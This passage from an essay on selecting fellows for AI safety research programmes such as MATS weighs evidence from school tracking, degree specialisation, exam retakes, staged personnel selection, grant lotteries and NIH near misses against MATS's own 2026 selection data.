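*The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice* (Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg, 2017) uses a rule about when children start school. Children born in July usually start a year later than those born in June, so they are older when their parents and teachers choose a track, which makes them look more able. In recent data from two states, July-born children were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be in the high track at 14. Whether a child is born just before or just after the cut-off is close to random, so any later difference between the groups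 should come from the track or from starting school older.

The researchers then looked at the wages of men born between 1961 and 1976. After an adjustment for work experience, July-born men earned about 0.1% less than June-born men. At least 3.9% of children in these cohorts had moved up a track because of when they were born, so the estimated effect of moving up is

−0.1% / 0.039 ≈ −2.5%

Other versions of the calculation gave results up to +0.9%, and none was distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from −7.4% to 2.4% for the lowest estimate and from −5.0% to 6.8% for the highest. The results are therefore consistent with a gain of a few per cent, but not with one as large as the raw wage gaps between people who completed different tracks, which were 16% between low and medium and 23% between medium and high.

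The track had so little effect because many pupils later switched. July-born children were 5.2 percentage points more likely to attend the high track at 14, but only 2.0 points more likely to graduate from an ordinary high-track school. Pupils from the medium track could also move at about 16 to a specialised school that qualified them for university. When Dustmann and colleagues also counted graduates of these schools, the difference in graduation disappeared. Some people also moved the other way, finishing the high track but not completing a degree.

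A randomised experiment in Kenya also found that marginal pupils gained nothing from the higher class. The German evidence concerns only marginal pupils, whose parents and teachers could reasonably have chosen either track. It does not show what happens to a brilliant child in the lowest track, or whether Germany would do better to sort everyone later.

Early sorting may do most harm when people cannot reverse it, which would explain why the Finnish and German results differ. Finnish children who were not selected at 11 had no easy way to change track later, while German pupils had one at 16. But the Finnish studies cover all pupils, so the contrast could have other causes. Conditions for Germany's second route were also unusually favourable, because universities had to admit people mainly on their school marks, whichever kind of high-track school they came from, and the state funded schools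 fairly equally.

### Early and late specialists in Britain

Students choosing a degree are closer to fellowship applicants in age and in what they have to decide. English students apply to study a particular subject while still at school, whereas Scottish students usually study several subjects for two years at university before they specialise. Graduates from both countries enter much the same labour market.

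Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, used this difference to test whether university teaches people what suits them. If degrees only provided skills, Scottish graduates should be more likely to take a job unrelated to their degree, because they would lose fewer specialised skills by doing so. They were instead about six percentage points less likely to take one, a moderately large difference given that about 42% of them did.

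It seems unlikely that Scots are simply less inclined to change direction. Malamud found that Welsh graduates, who specialise as early as English ones, were no less likely to take unrelated jobs. There was also no clear difference between English and Scottish postgraduates, whose courses are specialised in both countries. During their degrees, when changing was easier for them, 18% of Scottish students changed subject, compared with 7% of English students.

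*Breadth vs. Depth* estimates the cost of a poor match. Graduates who took a job unrelated to their degree earned about 7% less in their first year than those who did not, but the gap had closed six years after graduation. They were also less likely to say that their degree had helped them get an interesting job. Some of the initial gap may reflect the kind of people who switch fields, but then it would be surprising that they caught up completely.

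If early specialisation causes six more graduates in every 100 to switch, and each loses 7% of a year's pay, average pay falls by only about 0.4%. The longer specialised training could easily make up for this, and Malamud found no significant difference in average pay between English and Scottish graduates. The main reasons to specialise later are therefore to help people who would otherwise choose badly and to gain benefits other than pay.

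### Choosing a research area, a mentor and a career

A fellowship commits people to a research area, a mentor and sometimes a career route, and it does not need to settle all three at once. In MATS's summer 2026 round, applicants could name streams that interested them on the first form but did not apply to or rank streams until the final stage. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports the results for the 108 people who accepted an offer.

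| Where the fellow's stream was on their list | Fellows |
|---|---|
| First choice | 40 (37%) |
| Second or third choice | 26 (24%) |
| Fourth choice or lower | 24 (22%) |
| Not on the list | 18 (17%) |

Many of the 18 in the last row had not submitted a list. Among the other 90, 73% joined one of their top three choices. Streams also ranked a fair number of applicants who had not named them on the first form. Some of these applicants had named no streams, like about 10% of finalists in the empirical track and two governance and policy tracks. MATS concludes that applicants and streams can find each other late, and suggests making the early questions about streams more optional or dropping them for most people.

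(The analysis counts 1,059 applicants in the final stage, whereas MATS's description of the process gives about 600. The lower figure may cover only the empirical track. If the higher one is right, almost half of all applicants reached the streams, rather than the quarter estimated earlier.)

MATS's recommendation is sensible, but the data do not fully support its claim that naming streams early gives applicants no real advantage. The analysis covered only people who reached the final stage. By then, MATS had applied its multiplier for relevant experience in the empirical track, presumably using the streams named on the first form. An applicant who named streams far from their experience could therefore miss the final stage, where applicants can choose again. If MATS makes the early questions optional, it should also stop using the answers to apply the multiplier.

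The figures also don't show that late matches lead to better research. MATS could check this by comparing mentors' ratings of fellows who named their stream at the start with ratings of fellows who found it later. The comparison would need care because people who know what they want from the start may differ in other ways.

It seems reasonable to ask applicants for one or two broad research tracks at the start, since a programme needs to know whether to give someone a coding test or a policy exercise. The programme can let them change track after the work sample, when they have a better idea of what the work involves. Applicants can leave the choice of mentor until the final stage, when mentors have some of their work to judge.

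A programme could also delay the choice of mentor until after the fellowship begins. If a fellow spent a week with each of two mentors before choosing, they would lose only the week with the mentor they turned down, which is about 8% of a 12-week fellowship or 5% of a five-month one. But mentors, whose time is already scarce, would have to brief twice as many people. Delaying the choice would work best in streams with several mentors, where a fellow can move to a different project without much extra work.

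The choice of career can wait longest, because the fellowship helps people find out whether they want to do research. Asking for a theory of change in application essays may push applicants to commit too early if reviewers prefer those with a firm career plan. Reviewers could instead reward applicants who name two plausible routes and explain what would help them choose.

Malamud points out that a shorter period of experimentation is better for people who already know what suits them. A professor with a well-developed research agenda would gain little from sampling other people's projects, so a programme could match them with a collaborator straight away. A physicist who has just discovered AI safety would learn much more from a few weeks of trying different work.

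Competition between programmes could push everyone to commit too early. *Early and late matching to career* (2009), a post on a market design blog, connects Malamud's findings to "unraveled" markets, where matches are worse because they happen too early. If fellowships start making earlier offers to compete for the same candidates, they could agree on a date before which no candidate has to accept one.

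### Exploring when time is short

Delay may do more harm in AI safety than in other fields, because many forecasters expect AI to do much of the research within a few years. British graduates who took a job unrelated to their degree had six years to catch up, but someone who starts a fellowship in 2027 may not have that long.

Suppose a person has *T* weeks in which their work will be useful, and spends *t* of them exploring. Exploration is worthwhile if it raises their productivity in the remaining weeks by a fraction of at least *t* / (*T* − *t*). The table shows the improvement needed.

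| Useful time left | 2 weeks exploring | 3 months exploring | 1 year exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 33% | Never worthwhile |
| 3 years | 1.3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10 years | 0.4% | 3% | 11% |

Two weeks of exploration are easy to justify even for someone with only a year left, but a full year is hard to justify for someone with three years left, unless they would otherwise choose very badly. The calculation assumes that every week of work is equally valuable and that exploring produces only information. If early work matters more because it can influence AI systems that companies are about to build, exploration must bring a larger improvement to be worthwhile. A smaller improvement is enough if fellows learn useful skills or produce results while they explore.

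Rapid progress also makes narrow training riskier. If someone trains for only one kind of experiment, AI may soon be able to run it more cheaply than they can. Short timelines are therefore a reason to decide quickly but make the decision easy to reverse.

The evidence on measurement error applies to adults as much as to children. An applicant just below a cut-off could easily have been above it on another day, so a single test is a weak basis for a lasting commitment. The evidence that abilities change applies much less to adults. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, note that researchers regard cognitive abilities as among the most stable psychological traits, and PsyPost reports that they are much less stable in early childhood. For adults, the greater uncertainty is probably about which work suits them. Malamud's graduates are the closest comparison,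 but they chose between subjects such as physics and law, not between two mentors in the same field.

Germany's experience suggests that a poor first placement need not do lasting harm, but a fellowship cannot assume the same for its fellows. German universities had to accept marks from the alternative route, whereas AI safety employers rely on trusted endorsements. A badly matched fellow may leave with a lukewarm reference from the only mentor who saw their work. A programme could reduce this risk by checking after three or four weeks whether each match is working, letting fellows change mentors if it is not, and asking the new mentor for the reference.

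## Dividing selection into stages and setting the cut-offs

Most fellowships select in several rounds, which gives a strong applicant several chances to fall just short through bad luck. Programmes accept this risk because thorough assessment takes a lot of reviewers' and mentors' time. They use a quick screen to reduce thousands of applicants to hundreds, then assess those who remain more thoroughly.

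### How losses add up

Suppose a programme has three rounds, and each keeps 80% of the strong applicants who reach it. If the rounds make independent mistakes, the share of strong applicants left at the end is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Across all the rounds, the programme rejects almost half the people it wants, although no single round seems harsh. A nomination requirement counts as another round and adds to these losses.

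The mistakes are usually correlated. If all three rounds would reject the same 20% of strong applicants, the first round removes them all and the other 80% get through. Real programmes fall somewhere between this case and fully independent mistakes. If strong applicants' scores in any two rounds correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, about 61% pass all three.

This isn't a reason to make the rounds more alike. Rounds that reject the same strong applicants also tend to pass the same weak ones, so the later rounds cost money and add little information. A new round is most useful when it tests something the earlier ones could not.

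MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the full counts for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 40% |
| Went further with at least one stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

By this count, 638 of the 804 finalists chose the empirical track, which is probably where MATS's lower figure of about 600 comes from. The higher figure of 1,059 includes everyone who listed a stream to apply to.

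The first two rounds probably made correlated mistakes, because a language model scored both and relied partly on the same materials. An applicant whose CV understated their ability could lose marks in both rounds. The streams could correct this with interviews and work tests, but only for applicants who got that far.

### Passing every test or adding up the scores

Plant breeders select in stages because they can't afford full field trials for hundreds of new varieties. The statistician William Cochran worked out much of the mathematics of such problems in *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951). The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied similar ideas to people in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). They judged a test by how much it improved an organisation's decisions, minus the cost of testing. By that standard, a less accurate process can be better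 if it is much cheaper.

An employer with several test scores can require candidates to pass every test, or add the scores and take the highest totals. Adding the scores lets a great strength make up for a weakness. Someone with outstanding research ideas and slightly weak coding could get in on their total, but would fail if coding had its own pass mark.

Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, used simulations to compare adding up each candidate's test scores with screening candidates in stages. Adding up the scores produced better expected performance among the people selected. It also gave the employer more overall value in most of the simulated conditions, even though every candidate had to take every test.

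*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a worked example for a statistics package, shows that interviewing only some applicants can work almost as well as interviewing all of them. In the example, an employer chooses 100 people from 500 using three cheap assessments and an interview. If all 500 take the assessments and the interview, those chosen perform 0.586 standard deviations above the average applicant, and selection costs $500,000. If only the top quarter on the cheap assessments are interviewed, those chosen perform 0.570 standard deviations above the average applicant, and selection costs $162,500.

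The small gap is partly due to chance, because the staged result comes from only 5,000 simulated applicants. Calculating the result directly from the same assumptions gives about 0.54, so the staged process loses about 8% of the benefit rather than 3%, though it still saves two-thirds of the cost. A fellowship with thousands of applicants and few reviewers will usually have to accept this kind of loss.

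A programme that selects in stages can reduce the loss of accuracy by carrying scores forward. Reviewers often treat everyone who passes a round as equal from then on, which discards information the programme has already collected. If the final decision adds the earlier scores to the later ones, weighted by how well each predicts performance, the programme gets some of the accuracy of scoring every applicant on every measure, at close to the cost of selecting in stages.

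Separate pass marks make sense where nothing can make up for a missing skill. Abram Demski's MATS stream works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes an applicant's fit for the stream as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Under that rule, someone who scores 5 on both (5 × 5 = 25) beats someone who scores 9 and 1 (9 × 1 = 9), although both scores add up to 10. Even so, the stream doesn't impose strict minimums, and according to its description, someone with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit.

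### How strict the first screen should be

In a hypothetical programme, 100 of the 2,000 applicants are strong. 80% of the strong applicants would pass the programme's work test, as would 10% of the rest. The programme can't easily grade 2,000 tests, so it screens the applications first. A loose screen keeps 90% of the strong applicants and 40% of the others, while a strict one keeps 60% and 10%. The results below assume that the screen and the test make independent mistakes.

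| | Strict screen | Loose screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests to grade | 250 | 850 | 2,000 |
| Strong applicants who pass | 48 | 72 | 80 |
| Others who pass | 19 | 76 | 190 |
| Total who pass | 67 | 148 | 270 |

The loose screen finds 24 more strong people than the strict one but requires 600 more tests, or 25 for each extra strong person. If a test takes half an hour to grade, that is about 12 hours of work per person, which seems worthwhile for someone who may do years of useful research. Removing the screen would find only another eight strong people and require 144 more tests for each.

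Loosening the screen would probably require more than 25 extra work tests for each strong applicant gained. Strong applicants who fail a strict screen may look unimpressive on the work test for the same reasons. If only 60% of the 30 extra strong applicants passed the work test, the programme would gain 18 people instead of 24, or one for every 33 extra tests.

A looser screen can also make the final cohort worse. Suppose the programme has 60 places and chooses at random among those who pass the work test. It would admit about 43 strong people after the strict screen but only about 29 after the loose one, because about half of those who pass would not be strong. To benefit from the looser screen, the programme needs a good way to choose among the 148 who pass, such as interviews. It should at least keep the screening scores, which show which 67 of them would also have passed the strict screen.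 It could then choose only from those 67 and do no worse than before.

MATS's first screen was loose by this standard, since it kept 90% of applicants. The language model also advised on which streams suited each applicant. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended 97.7% of the applicant–stream pairs in which the stream later ranked the applicant. But the model recommended 91% of all pairs, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of the ranked pairs.

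The streams also saw the recommendations before they ranked anyone, and the analysis covers only people who reached the final stage. Streams ranked about 6% of the applicants the model strongly recommended to them, 2% of those it weakly recommended and under 1% of those it advised against. The recommendations are informative enough to help streams decide whose application to read first, but not to choose fellows.

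### When an applicant is worth a place

How low should the final cut-off be? Let *p* be the chance that an applicant succeeds, *B* the gain if they do, and *C* the cost of a wasted place if they don't. The expected value of admitting them is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a success is three times the harm of a wasted place, the programme should admit anyone with more than a 25% chance of success. Most fellowships would be uncomfortable with a bar this low, because up to three-quarters of the borderline people they admitted would not succeed.

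In the example above, the loose screen added 81 people to those who passed the work test, and 24 of them (30%) were strong. With unlimited places, admitting all 81 would be worthwhile if one success made up for at least 2.4 wasted places, ignoring the cost of the extra tests.

A place at MATS costs up to about $43,000 for the stipend and computing, plus living and travel expenses. It also takes at least an hour of a mentor's time each week. Some of this is still useful if the fellow does badly, since they may learn something or discover that research doesn't suit them. The gain from a success is much harder to estimate. It should include only what the fellow achieves because of the programme, and a very strong applicant might have done well without it.

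The rule assumes that the programme can add a place whenever someone is worth one. But most selective fellowships have a fixed number of places because mentors can supervise only so many people. A programme with fixed places should admit the applicants with the highest expected value until it is full, even if it rejects others who meet the rule's threshold.

With fixed places, a false negative costs only the difference between the rejected person and the one admitted instead. If *B* and *C* are the same for everyone, the expected loss from choosing the wrong person is

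(p₁ − p₂)(B + C)

where *p*₁ is the rejected applicant's chance of success and *p*₂ is that of the person who took the place. If those chances are 50% and 45%, the loss is a twentieth of *B* + *C*. Looking back, if the person admitted also turns out well, the mistake may have cost the programme nothing.

Most errors near the cut-off therefore do little harm, and a programme shouldn't spend many hours deciding between its 120th and 121st applicants. Rejecting exceptional people does much more harm, because their *B* may be many times the average. A false negative also does much more harm when places are empty, because nobody replaces the person rejected. Żurek found that some fellowships were not filling their places. Some of these may have set their cut-offs too high, unless they are limited by mentors' time.

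### Neel Nanda's trial phase

Neel Nanda's MATS stream, which studies interpretability, tests applicants for much longer before admitting them. They choose a research problem, spend about 12 hours on it (20 at most), and submit a write-up and a summary of what they learned. They can use AI tools, since Nanda wants to see how they would work in practice, but he holds them responsible for the quality of the result.

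In the later stages, about 32 people enter a five-week online phase, and about eight continue to the 12-week in-person research phase (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). In the previous cohort, participants spent the first three weeks of the online phase learning part-time and the last two on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose who would continue mainly by their sprint results.

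This lets him observe people doing much the same work as they would in the fellowship. It also gives people from outside the field a chance to get in. In one earlier cohort, five of his eight fellows had little previous experience of interpretability. A programme that gave most weight to directly relevant experience might have rejected them.

Nobody seems to have published data on how well sprint results predict later research. A person's result depends partly on their partner, and two weeks is short for research, so a lucky choice of problem could matter a lot. The long application and full-time sprint also rule out some capable people with demanding jobs or young children.

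The trial is expensive too. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that people who leave after the training phase receive $4,800. At that rate, paying 32 people costs about $154,000, or $19,000 for each of the eight who continue, which is as much as MATS now pays a fellow for the full 12 weeks.

But the money pays for training as well as selection. In the same earlier cohort, five people whom Nanda didn't take found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, has also planned to interview participants whom Nanda can't take. A trial phase is easier to justify when several mentors can recruit from it, because a good candidate whom one mentor rejects may still find another.

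### Exceptions to the cut-off at MATS

MATS also let some people into the final stage of the summer 2026 round even though their composite scores were too low to qualify. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares how often streams ranked them.

| Group | People | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| All finalists on the empirical track | 791 | 147 (19%) |
| Advanced for a top-10% coding score | 14 | 5 (36%) |
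| Lowest-scoring regular entrants | 14 | 0 |
| Advanced on the language model's stream advice, excluding those matched only to Nanda | 118 | 13 (11%) |
| Nanda's trainees who passed the cut-off | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Nanda's trainees below the cut-off | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Other rejected applicants | 892 | 0 |

MATS concludes that the coding exception "added clear value" because streams ranked five of the 14 people it let through and none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants. The comparison is weak because those regular entrants can't have been people who narrowly cleared the cut-off. Composite scores run from 0 to 4, and they averaged only 0.06, while the rejected applicants averaged 1.78. They may have reached the final stage through another track. MATS gives the cut-off as 0.00, which must be an error if so many people with higher scores missed it.

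The people advanced for their coding averaged 2.55, slightly above the average finalist, so they were hardly weak candidates by MATS's measure. Finalists as a whole are a fairer comparison. If the coding group had the same 19% chance of being ranked as other finalists, there would still be about a one in ten chance that five or more of the 14 were ranked. The exception looks harmless and may well have helped, but 14 people are too few to tell.

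The results for Nanda's trainees are also ambiguous. Streams ranked those above and below the cut-off equally often, which might suggest that the composite missed something important. However, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes the rankings of those below the cut-off mostly to Nanda's separate process, so these rankings may show only that he wanted to keep people whose work he had already seen. That would still be a reason to doubt the composite as a guide to what he values, but not evidence that other mentors would have chosen the same people.

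Streams could not rank any of the 892 rejected applicants because they never received their applications, as MATS acknowledges elsewhere. The number ranked would have been zero even if all 892 had been brilliant, so it can't show whether the cut-off was right. Yet MATS uses this figure as a baseline when it says that the people advanced on the language model's advice did better than rejected applicants. To learn anything about the rejected group, MATS would have to send some of their applications to the streams.

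### Hard floors and second routes

MATS recommends going further and setting a hard floor, so that streams would not see finalists in the bottom 30% to 40% by composite score. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* justifies this by saying that such applicants essentially never get ranked, but its own figures show that streams ranked about 32 of the 173 people in the bottom 30%. That is 18%, compared with 24% of everyone above them. A floor at the 30th percentile would have saved 30% of the reviews but excluded a quarter of the people whom streams ranked.

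The figures also vary too erratically for a natural cut-off to be visible. Streams ranked 30% of the people in the third-lowest tenth, 2% in the fourth and 28% in the fifth. Some of the successful low scorers may have come in through the exceptions. If so, a hard floor would exclude the people those exceptions were meant to help.

MATS's figures for all 1,683 empirical-track applicants show a smoother pattern. The last column is calculated from the other two.

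| Composite score | Reached the final stage | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, among those who reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 100% | 29% | 29% |

The composite clearly helps predict whom streams will like, and people in the highest fifth deserve the most attention. But about 22 of the 147 people whom streams ranked, or 15%, came from the lowest three-fifths. These were not typical low scorers, because MATS had usually let them through on the strength of other evidence. That evidence seems to have helped MATS find people whom a rule based only on the composite would have rejected.

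A programme can build this into its design by giving applicants two ways to pass. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the strict screen keeps 60% of strong applicants and 10% of the rest. The programme could add an equally strict screen based on different evidence, such as a short test instead of a CV, and advance anyone who passes either one. If the screens' errors are independent, together they keep 84% of strong applicants and 19% of the others. The programme then grades 445 work tests and finds 67 strong people.

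This is nearly as many as the loose screen finds, with about half the tests. Compared with using the strict screen alone, finding each extra strong person takes about ten more work tests, plus running the second screen. The advantage shrinks if the two screens tend to miss the same people, so a second language-model score based on the same CV would add little, while a sample of code or research might add a lot.

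Floors are still useful for skills that the work requires. For a stream that mainly runs experiments, a programme could reject applicants who can't write a simple program. It should set the floor low and test the skill directly rather than use a weighted total, because a low total can hide an exceptional score on the part that matters.

### Lotteries among near-equals

No matter how a programme sets its cut-off, some applicants just above and just below it will be almost equally good. Several research funders now choose among such applicants by lottery. Experts reject weak proposals and sometimes select the very best for funding, then the funder draws the remaining winners at random.

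The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports that agreement between peer reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine. Suppose these figures measure how reliable the average score is, and that scores follow a bell curve. If two proposals' average scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring proposal is then the better one only about 55% of the time with three reviewers and 59% with nine.

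A lottery would pick the better of two proposals 50% of the time. Once a programme has the scores, taking the higher-scoring proposal is only slightly more accurate on average, and may not be if the scores are biased. The case for a lottery therefore depends on other benefits, such as saving reviewers' time, reducing bias or attracting different applicants.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery since 2022, in a trial it has extended to 2028. About 60% of proposals meet the quality threshold, and all of these enter the draw. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

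Most of that increase seems to have come from a change in who applied, since the Asian share of applications rose by the same six percentage points, from 13% to 19%. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, likewise found a disproportionate rise in Asian and British Asian applicants. People may be more willing to apply when they trust the process, though other things could have changed at the same time. But if the number of grants stays the same, a 70% rise in applications cuts the average applicant's chance of winning by about 40%, and experts still have to check every proposal against the threshold.

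The Natural Environment Research Council, another British funder, uses a narrower lottery. Since 2023 it has been able to draw at random among proposals rated just below the top tier. NERC (2025) compared about 600 applications before the change with about 600 after it. The gap in success rates between White applicants and those of other ethnicities fell from about 16 percentage points to 9, but this drop was within the range expected by chance.

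The draw also happened to favour minority applicants. A typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals could have done little to close it, because a lottery can't undo bias in the ratings that decide who enters. NERC still sees randomisation as a low-effort way to spare panels from ranking proposals near the cut-off. After its own trials and simulations, the Metascience Unit concluded that the evidence so far doesn't show that lotteries are highly effective.

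Applicants' reactions to lotteries vary. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the outcome (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). In *Sceptics and champions* (2025), Davies and Ingram studied a partly random round for research culture funding and found that some participants worried about fairness and quality. They recommend showing people how much chance already affects ordinary peer review.

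A fellowship has less reason than a grant agency to use a lottery for final offers, because mentors will work with their fellows every week and their preferences may reflect a good match as well as general quality. A lottery is better suited to deciding who reaches the final stage. MATS could advance everyone well above the composite cut-off, reject those far below it, and choose at random among those in between. The streams would read the same number of applications, and the lottery would also help MATS measure the effect of its cut-off. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues similarly used a New Zealand lottery to measure the effect of grants in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*.

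### Applicants' time

A programme that counts only its own hours will tend to set applicants too much work, because they do most of it for free. For the summer 2026 round, MATS said that most people finished the first application in one to two hours. At an hour and a half each, the 2,203 applicants would have spent about 3,300 hours on it, or 26 hours for every offer. The application for January 2027 takes a few hours, not counting the coding test for the empirical track.

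In the example of 2,000 applicants, the looser screen required 25 more work tests for each additional strong applicant. If each test takes four hours, applicants spend 100 hours in total for the programme to avoid one false negative. Paying them $40 an hour would cost $4,000, less than a tenth of what MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. The looser screen would probably still be worth it at that price.

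Payment would also keep some good people in the process. An applicant who can't afford an unpaid day of testing may drop out, and the programme will record this as a lack of interest. MATS has promised a paid work test to some shortlisted applicants to its residency for senior researchers. Junior applicants usually have less money, so the case for paying them is at least as strong.

If a programme can't pay applicants for their work, it can make the work shorter or more useful to them. Nanda designed his research task to teach people something even if he rejected them, and some unsuccessful applicants have told him that it persuaded them to pursue research. A generic coding test teaches people much less. Programmes could let applicants reuse a recent score, which would save time for people applying to several fellowships. They should also publish how many people pass each round, so that applicants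 can decide whether a long test is worth taking.

### Delay

Extra rounds also take weeks. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on 6 September and planned to send offers in early to mid-November. The cohort starts on 19 January, 19 weeks after the deadline. Nanda's summer 2026 round took 23 weeks from its 23 December deadline to its 1 June start.

A slow process loses candidates who have other options, and they are often the best ones. In one case from the statistics package's worked example, 70% of people accept their offers and stronger candidates are somewhat more likely to decline. The average score of those who join is 1.30 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 for everyone who received an offer. This 7% loss is about as large as the loss from using stages in the same example. An extra round that improves selection slightly could therefore do more harm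 than good if it delays offers by a month.

Late rejections can also harm applicants, because someone who keeps their summer free for a fellowship may find that other programmes have filled up by the time they hear. Nanda reduced this problem in 2026 by giving decisions in mid-March, about 11 weeks before the research phase.

Programmes can save time without dropping a round. They can contact referees while applicants take the work test, book interview slots before the results are in, and send clearly strong candidates straight to mentors. They can also make early offers to people whom every reviewer rates highly and use the remaining weeks to assess those near the cut-off, as long as nobody has to accept before the other fellowships have replied.

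## Letting rejected applicants try again

A fellowship that wrongly rejects someone can correct the mistake if that person applies again. MATS is moving to three rounds a year, so the mistake may delay them by only a few months. But many rejected applicants never reapply, and those who do may not be the ones who would gain most. Economists have studied this problem in the French preparatory classes, where almost every student can try again.

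### Repeating a year in France

Preparatory students who are disappointed with their offer after the entrance exams can turn it down, repeat the second year, usually at the same preparatory school, and retake the exams. About a quarter of all students do so. This is risky, because they may do worse the second time and can very rarely repeat again.

Landaud and Maurin (2025), in *The Choice of Retaking Competitive Exams*, followed 29,206 students who first took the Mines-Ponts exam between 2012 and 2016. Ten selective programmes share this exam. Repeaters have two rankings, so it is easy to see how much they improve. To estimate what other students would have gained from retaking the exam, the researchers used regression discontinuity at the programmes' admission cut-offs.

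About 12% of students who just missed a more prestigious programme repeated the year, compared with 10% of those who just got in. The two groups were otherwise alike. So about 2% of students near a cut-off would repeat if they narrowly missed it but not if they narrowly cleared it. Between their first and last attempts, students just below the cut-offs also climbed about 0.6 percentile ranks more on average than those just above, counting people who didn't repeat as zero. If that small group accounts for the whole difference, its members gained on average

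0.6 / 0.018 ≈ 33 percentile ranks

where 0.018 is the gap in repeat rates before rounding. Students who repeated even though they had just cleared a cut-off gained 38. The estimate of 33 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 51, so the two gains could easily be equal.

These figures leave out the bonus of about 15 percentile ranks that first-time candidates receive. Including it reduces the gains to about 20 and 24, which better reflect how much repeating improves a student's choice of programme. The averages also exclude repeaters who did not get a final ranking, about one in ten of those who had just cleared a cut-off.

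The estimate covers only the 2% of students whose decision to repeat depended on narrowly missing a cut-off. Almost nine in ten students near the cut-offs would not have repeated either way, and nobody knows whether they would have gained as much from repeating. The study does suggest that eagerness to try again is a poor guide to how much someone will improve.

Rejected fellowship applicants will probably improve less than French repeaters, who get another year of full-time teaching, almost free, with weekly tests. Rejected fellowship applicants usually have to improve alone, often alongside a job.

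### Who takes the second chance

The table shows the share of students who repeated, by their first result. Low-income students are those who qualify for means-tested aid.

| First result | Men | Women | High-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Next 10% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Bottom 75% | 32.6% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 30.3% |

Women repeated less often than men with similar results, while income made little difference. An earlier version of the study, Landaud and Maurin (2021), in *Aim High and Persevere!*, looked at how each group responded to a narrow miss. Among high-income men, it raised the repeat rate by 2.9 percentage points from a base of about 15%, an increase of about a fifth. (The introduction says that about 20% of these men choose to repeat, which confuses the increase with the rate.)

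The study found no clear response among women or low-income men, but these groups were much smaller, and their confidence intervals include an effect as large as the one for high-income men. A difference in response between the groups is therefore plausible but unproven, though the lower repeat rate among women is well established.

Women repeat less often than men even in literary preparatory classes, where most students have no selective offer to lose, so fear of losing a good offer does not seem to explain the gap. Landaud and Maurin suggest that women may care less about small differences in prestige, or find another year of intense competition more unpleasant.

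The second chance did little to make access more equal. After first attempts, the share of high-income students in the top 15% was 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of low-income students. Once repeaters' new results were counted, the gap was still 10.0 points. The gap between men and women grew from 2.9 to 3.4 points. Landaud and Maurin calculate that if only low-income students could repeat, the income gap would fall to 6.7 points.

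A second chance offered to everyone on the same terms can therefore leave existing inequalities in place. In Germany, the chance to switch school tracks at 16 corrected early mistakes because many pupils used it. A fellowship that accepts repeat applications should check which rejected applicants reapply, and contact promising ones directly instead of relying on them to be confident enough to try again.

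### Narrow rejections in science

Research grants provide evidence on adults who have already chosen a research career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. It compared 623 near misses, who scored just below the funding line, with 561 narrow winners. The two groups had similar records before the decision.

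Over the next ten years, both groups published about the same number of papers per person, but the near misses' papers had more influence. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for narrow winners. The near misses also had about $290,000 less NIH funding each.

The comparison covers only scientists who later applied for or received another NIH grant, so it doesn't by itself show that rejection makes people stronger. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. If the weakest scientists left, the average among the rest would rise even if nobody had improved.

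Wang and colleagues tested this by removing narrow winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, so the researchers concluded that failure had probably improved some of those who persevered. But the test cannot rule out selection, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

Near misses can end up looking better than winners even if rejection improved nobody. Suppose there are ten scientists in each group, who will write 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 influential papers. Two winners, say those with 3 and 8 papers, leave for reasons unrelated to their work. The three weakest near misses leave because their research is going badly. If we then remove the weakest remaining winner to make the groups equal in size, the winners average 6.1 papers and the near misses 7.

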